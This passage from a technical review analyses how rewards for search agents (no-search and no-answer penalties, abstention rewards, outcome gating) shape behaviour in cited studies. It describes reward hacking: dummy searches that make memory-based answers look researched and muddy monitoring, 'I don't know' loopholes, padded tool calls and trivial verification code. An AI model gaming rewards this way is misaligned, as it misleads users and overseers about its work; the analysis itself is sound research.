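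The behaviour persisted in the next release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, reports 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4. These rates come from ChatGPT conversations graded by another model, so they depend on that model's accuracy. They are low, but a service with hundreds of millions of users would still produce many such responses.

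Williams and colleagues tried to forecast the rates by replaying earlier conversations through the new model. For GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, about a twentieth of the actual rate. This was their largest error for that model, and they attribute it mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. Tests of superficial tool use may therefore miss most cases if the tools behave differently from those in the real product.

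### The source cited for the risk

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might game their penalties, but the paper they cite, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), is about a different kind of reward hacking. It studied chat models trained on scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts which response people would prefer. Its main experiments involved no searches, required actions or penalties for skipping an action.

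When Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO on the raw scores, its score kept rising while its responses got worse. On one benchmark, after a correction for length, its responses won 0.1% of comparisons with those of the model before reinforcement learning, where equal quality would give 50%. The average response length more than doubled.

Fu and colleagues recommend a capped reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their version, which converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, raised the win rate to 70.8%. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic that extreme scores could destabilise.

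F1+ is already limited to values between −0.2 and 1. Such limits stop an agent from collecting ever more reward by exaggerating a feature such as length, but they don't stop it from gaining a fixed 0.1 with a dummy query. Fu and colleagues' results therefore neither show that agents game forced-action penalties nor offer a way to prevent it.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that each term a designer adds to a reward gives the model something new to exploit. F1+ adds two such terms, and the model can easily satisfy the one for searching without doing the intended work.

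### One wasted call or a pretence of research?

The best defence of the no-search penalty is that a single search avoids it, so an agent can't gain more from it by searching repeatedly. A dummy query raises the agent's reward by at most 0.1, uses one search-engine call, and adds three passages for the model to process. This is a minor waste compared with the chemistry agent that used up its budget on 18 calls.

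The outcome reward also discourages empty searches. If a good query raises the expected F1 by 0.2, its expected reward is 0.2 higher than a dummy query's, and training should favour it. The disappearance of vague queries in Yan and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this.

An agent must try good queries before training can reinforce them. An agent that settles on dummy queries avoids the penalty but doesn't get the practice the penalty was meant to encourage.

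If an agent searches only to avoid the penalty and then answers from memory, the transcript can mislead a reader because the answer appears to rest on evidence. Without the penalty, the agent could give the same answer without searching, and a cautious reader could see that it came from memory and check it. Limiting the reward to one call does not reduce this harm, because a single search is enough to give the false impression.

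Searches whose results the agent ignores also make monitoring harder. A designer who sees the search rate rise from 70% to 100% after adding the penalty cannot tell how many of the new searches influenced an answer. Before the penalty, the agent had less reason to run searches that didn't help, so the search rate better reflected how much it relied on retrieval.

Searching without using the results matters more when users rely on the search. An occasional wasted call is acceptable in exchange for stable training if a benchmark scores only the final answer. But when a research assistant shows users its searches as grounds for trusting an answer, an honest answer from memory would be better than the same answer with a search the agent didn't use. The calculator case makes this a practical concern for such products, although no one has shown that a penalty of 0.1 produces the same behaviour.

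## What does penalising silence do to honesty?

A no-answer penalty pushes an agent to answer every question, including those it should leave unanswered. How much this reduces honesty depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, which is zero under F1+.

### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer −λ, and silence −β, where silence for now includes saying "I don't know". An agent whose chance of being right is p expects

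p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

if it answers and −β if it doesn't. Answering therefore pays when

p > (λ − β) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0 and β = 0, the threshold is 0, which is why an ordinary outcome reward already trains an agent to guess. Setting β to 0.1 lowers the threshold to −0.1, which changes the best choice only when the agent has no chance of answering correctly, for example because the search corpus lacks the evidence. Abstaining is most useful on those questions, but F1+ gives an invented answer a higher reward than silence, whereas plain F1 rewards them equally.

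If errors are also penalised, the penalty for silence makes the agent less cautious. With λ = 1, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.50 when silence carries no penalty and 0.45 when β = 0.1. In the second case, an agent with a 47% chance of being right would answer, at an expected loss of 0.06, to avoid a certain loss of 0.1.

F1 complicates this by rewarding hedged answers. Suppose an agent thinks 1939 and 1941 are equally likely. If it picks one year, its expected F1 is 0.5. If it writes both, one of its two words matches the one-word reference, and its F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. Xu and colleagues found that early in training, F1 produced longer answers than exact match (a mean length of 2.85 against 2.42). This is consistent with hedging, but fuller phrasing would also lengthen answers.

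### The "I don't know" loophole

Under F1+, an agent that writes "I don't know" between answer tags avoids the no-answer penalty, so it receives the same reward as for a wrong answer and 0.1 more than for no answer.

This protects honest agents to some extent, since admitting ignorance is penalised no more than making something up. But an agent that has drifted into silence could escape the penalty by writing "I don't know" on every question. Its answer rate would return to 100% without it doing any more work. Accuracy rose in the F1+ runs, so this cannot have happened on a large scale there.

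A designer could close the loophole by counting "I don't know" as silence. An agent that honestly admitted it didn't know would then earn 0.1 less than one that fabricated an answer. Scoring "I don't know" separately from silence avoids this, as the illustrative values in the last column of the table show.

| Rollout ends with | F1+ | Loophole closed | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
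| "I don't know" as the answer | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Nothing | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

When blanks and admissions of ignorance are scored separately, the penalty for errors sets the confidence threshold for answering (one third here), and the no-answer penalty only discourages blanks. The checking program must recognise an admission of ignorance however the agent words it. Leaving abstention unpenalised is also risky, as the collapse results below show.

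### Agents that answer when they should abstain

Search agents lose much of their willingness to abstain even without a no-answer penalty, as the exact-match runs in *EchoSpec* showed. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, saw the same change in an agent that other researchers had trained for correctness. They compared it with the model it started from, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 80 multi-hop questions, and told both to write "I DON'T KNOW" if they could not solve a question. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

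| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33 | 32 | 15 |
| After training | 41 | 36 | 3 |

The trained agent gave eight more right answers than the original model, four more wrong ones, and twelve fewer admissions that it didn't know. Whether that is an improvement depends on λ, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the reward for a right one. The trained agent scores higher than the original model only if λ is below 2, and this threshold is rough because there were only 80 questions.

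Access to search may by itself make models less likely to abstain. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions concerned the future, rested on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or left out necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). Each had an answerable counterpart of similar length and topic. The models could make up to ten searches of Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses.

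| Average of nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions left unanswered | 53.6% | 47.7% |

The average overstates how widely search harms abstention, because most of the fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models fell by only 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, abstained slightly more often with search. (The paper prints 54.7% as the average abstention rate without search, but its nine entries average 53.6%.)

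The retrieved text had a much larger effect. Models abstained about 90% of the time or more when everything they retrieved suggested that the question had no answer, but less than 20% of the time when everything seemed to support an answer. Only 13–22% of the documents they retrieved for these questions suggested that the question was unanswerable, since encyclopedias mostly record what people know. A no-search penalty would push an agent to retrieve this one-sided evidence even when the question itself shows that no search can help.

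Instructions recovered some of the loss. When Xie and colleagues told six of the models that abstaining was a valid response, their abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by 1.5 points. A model that fails to abstain may therefore be able to abstain when its prompt allows it.

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeSearch* that search agents generally gave harmful responses to harmful requests more often than the models they were built on, and did so even more often after training for correct answers alone.

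### Rewarding abstention

A designer can reward abstention instead of penalising errors. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining r, the agent should answer when its chance of being right exceeds r. In the notation above, this is a no-answer penalty with a negative β.

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) set the abstention reward r separately for each question. They first estimated p, the success rate on that question of an agent trained without abstention, and raised any estimate below 5% to 5%. They then set r to 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. For a question with a 20% success rate, abstaining earns 0.80 when γ is 1 but only about 0.28 when γ is 0.2. At γ = 0.2, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining once the success rate passes about 25%.

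During training, they also adjusted r to the agent's behaviour. If a batch contained more abstentions than expected from the success rates, r fell, and if it contained fewer, r rose. It could fall as far as −1. If the expected abstention rate is 30%, their formula takes r in the example from 0.28 to below zero once the agent abstains on more than about 45% of the batch. The abstention reward then becomes a no-answer penalty that applies only while the agent abstains too often.

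Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on 5,000 questions, with or without a warm start on example searches from a larger model. The table gives averages over three multi-hop test collections. Precision is the share of attempted answers that were right.

| Start | Reward for abstaining | Accuracy | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Warm | fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
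| Warm | fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
| Warm | adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| Scratch | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| Scratch | fixed at 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Scratch | adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |

With a warm start, the adaptive reward reduced right answers by about 23 per 1,000 questions and wrong answers by about 157. That is a good trade for almost any user, and a better one than the fixed reward of 0.2 achieved.

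The agent may abstain less readily elsewhere. *EchoSpec* tested the released version on questions with missing evidence, using the agent's own prompt, and recorded no abstentions. The agent may have failed to abstain, or it may have abstained in words the test did not recognise, such as "not enough information".

In the run with a fixed reward of 0.05, the agent abstained on nearly everything and got nothing right, whereas an agent that maximised its expected reward would have abstained only on questions where its chance of being correct was below 5%. GRPO's normalisation probably explains much of this. When no rollout in a group is correct, normalisation cancels the size of the gap between the two remaining rewards, as in the earlier group of eight, and only their order matters. *KARL* (2026) found that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions had the most influence on how models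 learned to abstain. In such groups, any reward for abstaining that exceeds the reward for a wrong answer makes abstention more likely, and learning stops once every rollout abstains.

Liu, Yin and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem. They gave a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" only in groups without a correct answer, but their 3-billion-parameter model still defaulted to it on hard questions, which limited its accuracy. To counter this, they switched the bonus off early in training unless such responses fell below 5%, and applied it fully only once accuracy had levelled off. Even then, they withheld it on questions where the agent was still producing many different answers.

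### How an error penalty can silence an agent

Normalisation is not the only cause of silence. Che and colleagues proved that penalising errors but not abstention can teach a model to answer nothing, even when the algorithm preserves the size of the penalty. They call the rate at which this happens the collapse law.

When λ = 4.5, the best policy is to answer only if the chance of being right exceeds 4.5 / 5.5 = 0.818. Suppose half the training questions are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The average accuracy is 0.55, so a model that answers everything loses an average of 1.475 per question.

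The model uses the same parameters for every question, and at first they distinguish poorly between easy and hard ones. The losses on hard questions therefore push down the probability of answering on all questions. If the model could set this probability separately for each question, it would learn to answer the easy half.

To stop such a drift, designers normally rely on a term in the training objective that penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Che and colleagues showed that this term's pull fades along with the reward's push, because both contain the factor p(1 − p) described earlier, where p is the probability of answering. The table illustrates this for a model that originally answered 88% of questions, with a KL weight of 0.001 and all questions treated alike.

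| Probability of answering | Push towards silence | Pull towards the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1% | 0.0015 | 0.000009 |

At 0.1%, the pull is still more than 150 times weaker than the push, and both are almost too small to move the model, so it keeps drifting towards silence, but ever more slowly. A designer watching the reward would see it climb from about −1.3 towards zero, which looks like progress.

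A model that has almost stopped answering can in principle recover, by shifting its few remaining answers towards easy questions until answering is worthwhile again. In Che and colleagues' analysis, the recovery time grows exponentially with how much the model must learn to favour those questions.

The test used Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions and no search. The model was right 15–35% of the time on four fifths of the training questions and at least 90% of the time on the rest. Its first token had to be one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, on all three random seeds. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

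A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept everything else the same. Its median on easy questions stayed at 1.000, so that signal caused the collapse in the other runs. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was 0 and the KL gradient was less than one billionth, while the control's reward gradient was 108.

Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed by step 10 in its only training run. Its median probability of answering the easy questions stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then recovered to 1.0 before step 8,000. The mean was only 0.65, so the recovery was incomplete. Few designers would continue training for thousands of steps after the model had stopped answering.

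These experiments show that collapse can happen but don't measure how often it does. Che and colleagues built the training mixture so that answering everything would be a losing strategy, and they did not test refusals in free text. They note that other researchers have cut false answers with λ = 1 without runaway refusal, perhaps because their models were right often enough. *KARL*, however, reports irreversible early collapse with the same λ. A designer can check the main condition before training by comparing the model's average accuracy on the training questions with λ/(1 + λ).

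### The threshold under group normalisation

GRPO can also override the designer's threshold for answering. When answers are so rare that a group contains at most one, every value of λ has the same effect as λ = 1, as explained earlier. Training then favours answering when the chance of being right exceeds 0.5.

With λ = 4.5, this lowers the threshold from 0.818 to 0.5. Answering a question with a 70% chance of success loses 0.65 on average under the designer's rule, yet GRPO trains the model to answer it. The error penalty was supposed to prevent such answers. A designer can deliberately set the same 0.5 threshold with λ = 1, but *TIAR* (2026) criticises that choice for ignoring how hard the training questions are.

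A small λ produces the opposite distortion. *EchoSpec* used λ = 0.1, for which the threshold should be about 0.09. With standard GRPO, abstention on answerable questions rose to between 61% and 79% within 50 steps. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation restored control over the abstention rate. The full method includes this change, and its penalty helped the model abstain when evidence was missing. On one seed, the model abstained on 39.6% of these questions with λ = 0.1 and 20.6% with λ = 0.

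### Would a no-answer penalty prevent the collapse?

Che and colleagues did not study a penalty for silence, so what follows is an inference from the condition they did study. It assumes that the penalty applies to every abstention, including "I don't know" between answer tags.

Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. If that amount is β, a correct answer earns 1 + β, a wrong one β − λ, and silence 0. Dividing by 1 + β restores their original rule with a smaller error penalty, (λ − β)/(1 + β). A no-answer penalty of 0.1 thus turns λ = 4.5 into λ = 4. Collapse now requires the average accuracy to be below

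(λ − β) / (1 + λ)

which is the answering threshold again. To rule it out, β must exceed λ − (1 + λ) × average accuracy. For λ = 4.5 and an average accuracy of 0.55, that is 4.5 − 3.025 = 1.475, or about 1.48.

| λ | Collapse possible below, β = 0 | Collapse possible below, β = 0.1 | β needed at average accuracy 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 | none |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.35 |
| 4.5 | 0.818 | 0.800 | 1.48 |
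| 9 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 3.50 |

A penalty of 0.1 would make a difference only in a narrow range of average accuracy, such as 0.45 to 0.50 when λ = 1. It would not help when λ = 4.5 and average accuracy is 0.55.

A penalty of 1.48 would help prevent collapse, but it would also reduce the caution that the error penalty was meant to produce. It lowers the answering threshold from 0.818 to just under 0.55, so the agent would be trained to answer questions it gets wrong almost half the time. The penalty removes the danger of collapse only by making it worthwhile to answer everything. No single fixed β can avoid this, because the condition for collapse and the threshold for answering are the same expression.

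Under GRPO, the effect of raising β would be more abrupt. When only one rollout in a group answers and the rest stay silent, the threshold stays at 0.5 as long as β is smaller than λ, because a wrong answer still scores below silence. Once β exceeds λ, even a wrong answer scores above silence in such a group, so training favours answering however poor the agent's chances are.

### Answering in training and abstaining at deployment

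Che and colleagues' repair removes abstention from training altogether. The model must answer every question and report its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. Its reward is

α × (1 if correct, 0 if not) + 1 − (outcome − c)²

where the outcome is also 1 or 0. The squared term is the Brier score, which is best on average when c equals the true chance of being right. When the model is in use, the surrounding software shows the answer only if c exceeds the chosen threshold, such as 0.818, and otherwise reports that the model does not know.

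The correctness reward keeps a model from earning more by giving deliberately wrong answers. Without it, a model with a 30% chance of being right expects a reward of 0.79 if it answers honestly and reports 0.3 confidence, but it could earn 1 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0. When the correctness reward has a weight of α = 2, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average and the deliberate error still earns 1. Che and colleagues show that any α above 1 rewards accuracy, whatever the model's chance of being right.

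This design also forces an action, and more strictly than F1+ does, because the model cannot stay silent during training. It avoids the dishonesty of forced guessing because each guess comes with an estimate of its reliability, and guesses below a threshold never reach the user. A designer can change that threshold without retraining.

In the same experiments, the share of answers this model would release rose from 47% to about 80% at 1.5 billion parameters, while accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The single run at 7 billion parameters ended with 98% released and 94% accuracy. The confidence estimate was the weak point, since before this training it would have released only 47% of the smaller model's answers to questions the model got right more than 90% of the time.

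Che and colleagues took the model's confidence from a linear readout of its internal state, so it is unknown whether a model that writes its confidence in words would do as well. They also graded answers with a program, whereas a language-model judge that gave credit for vague answers would distort the confidence score.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) separately tested deciding at deployment whether to answer. They left Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a second component to estimate whether each of its answers was correct. For comparison, they used the model's own confidence, corrected on 500 held-out questions. At thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the trained selector released 30.9% of TriviaQA answers with an error rate of 14.5%, while the corrected confidence released 20.2% with an error rate of 23.0%. Training the model itself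 to abstain by reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain, though those runs used only 504 questions.

The selector beat the corrected confidence on NQ-Open, a dataset it had not trained on, but scored below a system that always abstained. Its confidence estimates had not carried over well enough to make answering worthwhile. Neither group tested a search agent, but one would face a similar problem whenever its search engine or corpus changed, because its chance of being right depends on what it retrieves.

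## Which other designs keep an agent acting?

A no-search penalty lowers the agent's reward by the same amount whether the skipped search would have found the answer or nothing. Most alternatives instead make the reward for a search depend on the answer that follows it, on the question, or on the evidence it finds. Others leave the reward alone and change the training examples, the prompt or the algorithm. Nearly all of these designs address searching, so they offer little help with an agent that has stopped answering.

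### Paying for searches only when the answer is right

Outcome gating ties the bonus for searching to the quality of the answer. In *LexiHorizon*, a 9-billion-parameter model searches the live web, and another language model grades its answers at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The answer reward, A, is 0.9 times the grade. With N tool calls, the total is

R = A + min(0.005 × N, 0.15) × A − penalties

| Grade of the answer | 2 calls | 30 calls or more |
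|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

These totals exclude the penalties and the final clipping of the reward to a fixed range. The bonus never raises an answer above one with a better grade, because a fully correct answer earns 0.90 even without a call.

Gating doesn't help when every attempt at a question fails. Suppose the agent samples 16 rollouts for a hard question and all 16 answers are wrong. A is 0 for each, so a rollout with 30 sensible queries earns the same as one that never searched. A no-search penalty would still score the two differently, but it would also favour a dummy query over no query.

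Easy questions have the opposite problem. Suppose all 16 rollouts are fully correct, and eight make five calls while eight make six. The five-call rollouts earn 0.9225 and the six-call rollouts earn 0.927. *LexiHorizon* divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, so the six-call rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the five-call rollouts get −1, the same gap as between right and wrong answers in an evenly split group. An agent can therefore gain by adding unnecessary calls to answers it already has right. A penalty of 0.05 for each detected repetition, about eleven times what one call can earn, discourages the crudest padding, but it would miss a varied but useless query.

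The trained model beat the one it started from on all three test collections, by 8.7, 3.9 and 2.1 percentage points. Every training run included the bonus, so how much of the gain came from the bonus is unknown.

Halving the model's context, the amount of text it could hold at once, from 128,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of valid answers from 99.9% to 67.0%, and accuracy on the first collection from 59.8% to 22.8%. *LexiHorizon* applies a no-answer penalty of 0.1, the same amount as in F1+, when the final answer is missing from its required box, but the run with the shorter context still lapsed into short, unfinished rollouts. The penalty may have had no effect there, because a clipping range that stopped at 0 would have cancelled it for silent rollouts. Either way, an agent that runs out of context before it can answer needs a longer context first.

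A second change hid all but the five latest tool results from the model to save context space, but kept its reasoning and queries visible. With this change, the agent made 54.9 calls per question instead of 29.5. The bonus stops growing at 30 calls, so it can't explain the calls beyond that.

### Charging for searches the question did not need

Agents trained on outcomes can also search too much. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained an agent on final answers alone and found that by step 50 it searched on almost every question. Late in training, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence. Adding a fixed penalty for searching lowered accuracy below that of the run without it, and training collapsed at around step 250, much as it did with the penalty for each search in *PiCA*.

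Part of the trouble is that the need for search changes as the model learns. The share of questions that the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Tang and colleagues therefore re-sort the questions during training. For each question, the agent makes one set of attempts with the search engine switched off and another with it on:

- If at least two attempts succeed from memory, the question does not need a search, and a fully correct answer loses an amount c for every search.
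- If none succeeds from memory but at least one succeeds with search, the question needs searching. The smallest number of searches in any successful attempt becomes the allowance, and a fully correct answer loses c only for searches beyond it.
- In all other cases the need is undetermined, and searches are free.

The table applies these rules to a fully correct answer that took three searches.

| Correct with search off | Correct with search on | Verdict | Charge for three searches |
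|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | not needed | 3c |
| 0 | 2, the quicker one after a single search | needed | 2c |
| 1 | 3 | undetermined | none |

The penalty for searching applies only when the answer is fully correct, so the agent loses no reward for searching on questions it still gets wrong. Tang and colleagues also start training without the penalty and add it only when accuracy on held-out questions stops improving.

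At 3 billion parameters, the agent answered 45.8% of questions correctly with 1.13 searches per question, compared with 41.2% and 1.47 for Search-R1. At 7 billion, it answered 48.7% correctly with 0.97 searches, while HiPRAG, which rewards individual search steps, answered 49.8% correctly with 2.19.

When the penalty for searching applied from the start of training, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 40.9%, which suggests that the agent gave up searching before it had learned to search well. When Tang and colleagues sorted the questions only once, before training, as in ProMMSearchAgent, accuracy was 42.8%. The 7B version still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory, compared with 82.8% for Search-R1.

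This design removes the agent's motive to pretend to research questions it can already answer, because each unneeded search now lowers its reward. But it has its own loopholes. Suppose c is 0.1 and the reference answer is "12 December 1991". After three unneeded searches, the full date earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while "December 1991" has an F1 of 0.8 and avoids the deduction, so an agent could earn more by leaving out the day. Average F1 dipped only slightly when the deduction was introduced and then held steady, so this can't have happened on a large scale.

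Luck can also distort the allowance. If one attempt guesses right after a single search, every other successful attempt is penalized for a second search, even if that search confirmed the answer. And when all attempts fail, with and without search, the agent gets no more guidance than it would from an ordinary outcome reward.

### Training searching and answering separately

*Beyond Outcome Reward* introduces DeSA, a method that splits training into two stages. In the first stage, a rollout earns 1 if the text it retrieved contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the agent's final answer. The second stage rewards only exact match. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A rollout counts as deficient if a search is missing, repeated or invalid.

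| Training | Deficient rollouts | Answer found in retrieved text | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 23.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
| After stage 1 | 14.6% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| After stage 2 | 7.0% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

Deficient rollouts became rarer in both stages, even though the second stage didn't reward searching. Averaged with equal weight over the seven test collections, DeSA's exact match was 2.7 points higher than Search-R1's at 3B and 2.2 points higher at 7B. Bamboogle, the smallest collection, accounted for 1.6 of the 2.7 points at 3B.

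Agents exploited the first stage's reward, which gave them nothing for answering. Exact match peaked after about 50 steps and then dropped abruptly as the agents lost the ability to answer well, even though the share of rollouts that found the answer kept rising. Switching stages just before the drop avoids this problem. Runs that switched later needed much more training to recover and were less stable.

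An agent that already knows an answer can also earn the first-stage reward by putting the answer in its query, so that the search engine returns a page containing it. No one has reported this, but nothing in the reward prevents it.

One variant of DeSA comes close to a forced-action penalty. In the first stage, it subtracted 0.2 from the reward of any rollout with a deficient search, such as a repeated or invalid query. After that stage, 5.1% of rollouts were deficient, compared with 14.6% without the penalty. But from about step 40 of training onwards, the agent found the answer less often, and its average exact match after both stages was 34.7% instead of 36.3%. The difference in final accuracy is small enough to be chance, but it gives no reason to expect an improvement from the penalty.

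Combining the two goals in a single stage, with half the reward for finding the answer and half for stating it, also did slightly worse than separating them. It reached 35.0%.

### Crediting each search for new evidence

A search agent may find half of what it needs and still give a wrong answer. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) reward such partial progress in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, a separate study despite the nearly identical title. They built 14,000 training questions, each broken into smaller questions paired with the Wikipedia passages that answer them.

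To answer one question, the agent has to identify Burma's monarch of 1171–1174, then the monarch's father, then the father's dynasty. In one rollout, a single search returned passages for the first and last steps, so it covered two thirds of the evidence and earned proportional credit. Later searches earn credit only for new evidence, so repeating a query earns nothing.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and compared two ways of using the credit. One adds it to the whole rollout's reward. The other leaves that reward unchanged and raises or lowers the probability of each query, depending on whether it found more or less than the queries at the same step in other rollouts.

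| Training reward | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Answer F1 only | 51.25 |
| With evidence credit for the whole rollout | 52.64 |
| With evidence credit for each query | 54.34 |
| The same credit for each query, shuffled between rollouts | 52.22 |

The shuffled run is a good control because it kept the amount of credit the same but often gave it to the wrong query. About two thirds of the gain disappeared, so the agent was mostly learning which queries worked, not just benefiting from a larger training signal. Huang and colleagues consulted these benchmarks while developing the method, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new questions.

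Evidence credit can partly fill the gap that outcome gating leaves when every answer is wrong. In a sample of saved rollouts, Huang and colleagues found 183 groups in which every answer scored zero. A version of evidence credit separated the attempts in 35 of those groups. In the rest, all the attempts had made equal progress, which often means they had made none.

Groups with tied answer scores were not the main source of the improvement either. Average F1 was 52.07 when the credit applied only to these groups and 54.02 when it applied only to the others. Restricting the credit also reduced its total amount, so the two figures don't cleanly measure each part's contribution. Still, they suggest that breaking ties, the main argument for a forced-action penalty, may matter less than better feedback on questions where the agent sometimes succeeds.

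The credit helped the agent find evidence more than it helped the agent use it. On 1,200 separate questions, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0% with hardly any more searches (2.55 per question, up from 2.45). But at the same level of coverage, the agent's answers were no better than before. An agent could earn the credit and then answer from memory, which is the behaviour that Proof-of-Use tries to detect. The credit also did not reduce the number of unanswered questions, which was 20 of the 1,200 with the credit and 19 without it.

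The main practical obstacle is that this method needs the supporting passages for every step of every training question, whereas a no-search penalty needs only a program that counts searches.

### A search reward that fades during training

If a search reward is useful only while the agent is learning to search, the designer can remove it during training. Song and colleagues removed theirs in one step. *SE-Search* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reduces its search reward gradually to zero over the first 150 of about 320 training steps.

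Their reward depends on whether the answer is right. At the start of training, it adds these amounts to a rollout's score:

| Distinct queries | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 3 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| 5 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

This design is nearly the reverse of outcome gating, since it rewards searches when the answer is wrong and penalises them when it is right. This gives the agent a reason to keep trying on questions it fails. A right answer from memory receives the same penalty as a right answer after one search, so the penalty never gives the agent a reason to skip its only search.

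A query counts only if it is long enough, no longer than 120 characters, and different enough from earlier ones. These checks reject single-letter queries and near-copies, but they don't reject five varied, irrelevant queries. On a question the agent can't answer, it gets as much reward for those as for five good ones.

GRPO, which Li and colleagues used, also interferes with fading out the query reward. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's normalisation cancels the shrinking weight on that reward, just as it cancels the size of a forced-action penalty. Training then keeps pushing the agent towards more queries almost as strongly until the weight reaches zero. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the reward fades as intended.

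The complete method also had the agent keep notes on what it found and rewarded notes that contained the answer. It gave a 3-billion-parameter model an average exact match of 0.420, compared with 0.336 for the better of two versions of Search-R1. In a shorter experiment that added the components one at a time, the query reward raised the average from 0.363 to 0.394. Over training, searches per question fell from 1.53 to 1.32 while accuracy rose. By the end, the agent searched about 1.54 times on multi-hop questions and about once on single-hop ones. But Li and colleagues did not compare the fading reward with a constant one, so the benefit of fading remains an assumption.

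### A warm start on examples rich in tool use

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ASTER*, trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve competition mathematics problems with a tool that runs Python code. One reward they tested was 1 for a correct answer if the model had used the tool, and 0 otherwise. Skipping the tool therefore reduced a correct answer's reward by ten times as much as skipping a search does under F1+.

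Tool use rose at first but often reverted to what Zhang and colleagues call shallow verification, in which the model worked out the problem in text and then ran trivial code to check the result. This is the mathematical counterpart of searching after the answer is settled, and the closest thing to a documented case of a model satisfying a forced-action rule without doing the intended work.

To fix this, they changed the model's behavior before reinforcement learning began. They had a larger model solve problems with the tool and kept 45,000 correct solutions. They then trained the small model to imitate some or all of these solutions and applied reinforcement learning as usual. The best results came from just 4,000 solutions, each with at least nine tool calls. The full set came second, and the 22,000 solutions with at most one call came last.

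Zhang and colleagues also tried warm starts with two sets of examples from other researchers, in which most solutions contained only one or two tool calls. Neither set led to better results than reinforcement learning without a warm start. One of them, which Yu and colleagues had used to restore tool use, led to about four calls per problem. A warm start seems to teach the model how much to use a tool as well as how to use it.

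The warm start's immediate effect was a poor guide to the final result. The model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 72.7% to 54.6% after the imitation stage, then rose to 85.0% with reinforcement learning.

Because the final training rewards only correct answers, the model has no tool-use reward to exploit, but it does become dependent on the tool. Zhang and colleagues trained one version with a limit of 50 calls per problem and another with a limit of 10. When tested with up to 256 calls, the 50-call version scored 83.0% and the 10-call version 77.7%. With only two calls, the 50-call version scored 32.3% and the 10-call version 51.5%. A search agent trained to rely on many searches might fail in the same way when searches are slow or expensive, though no one has repeated this experiment with a search engine.

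Deng and colleagues add a loss term, and Hao and colleagues use intervals of imitation. Both methods also leave the outcome reward unchanged. They repair damage that training causes, whereas a warm start changes how the agent behaves when training begins.

### Changing the prompt or the algorithm

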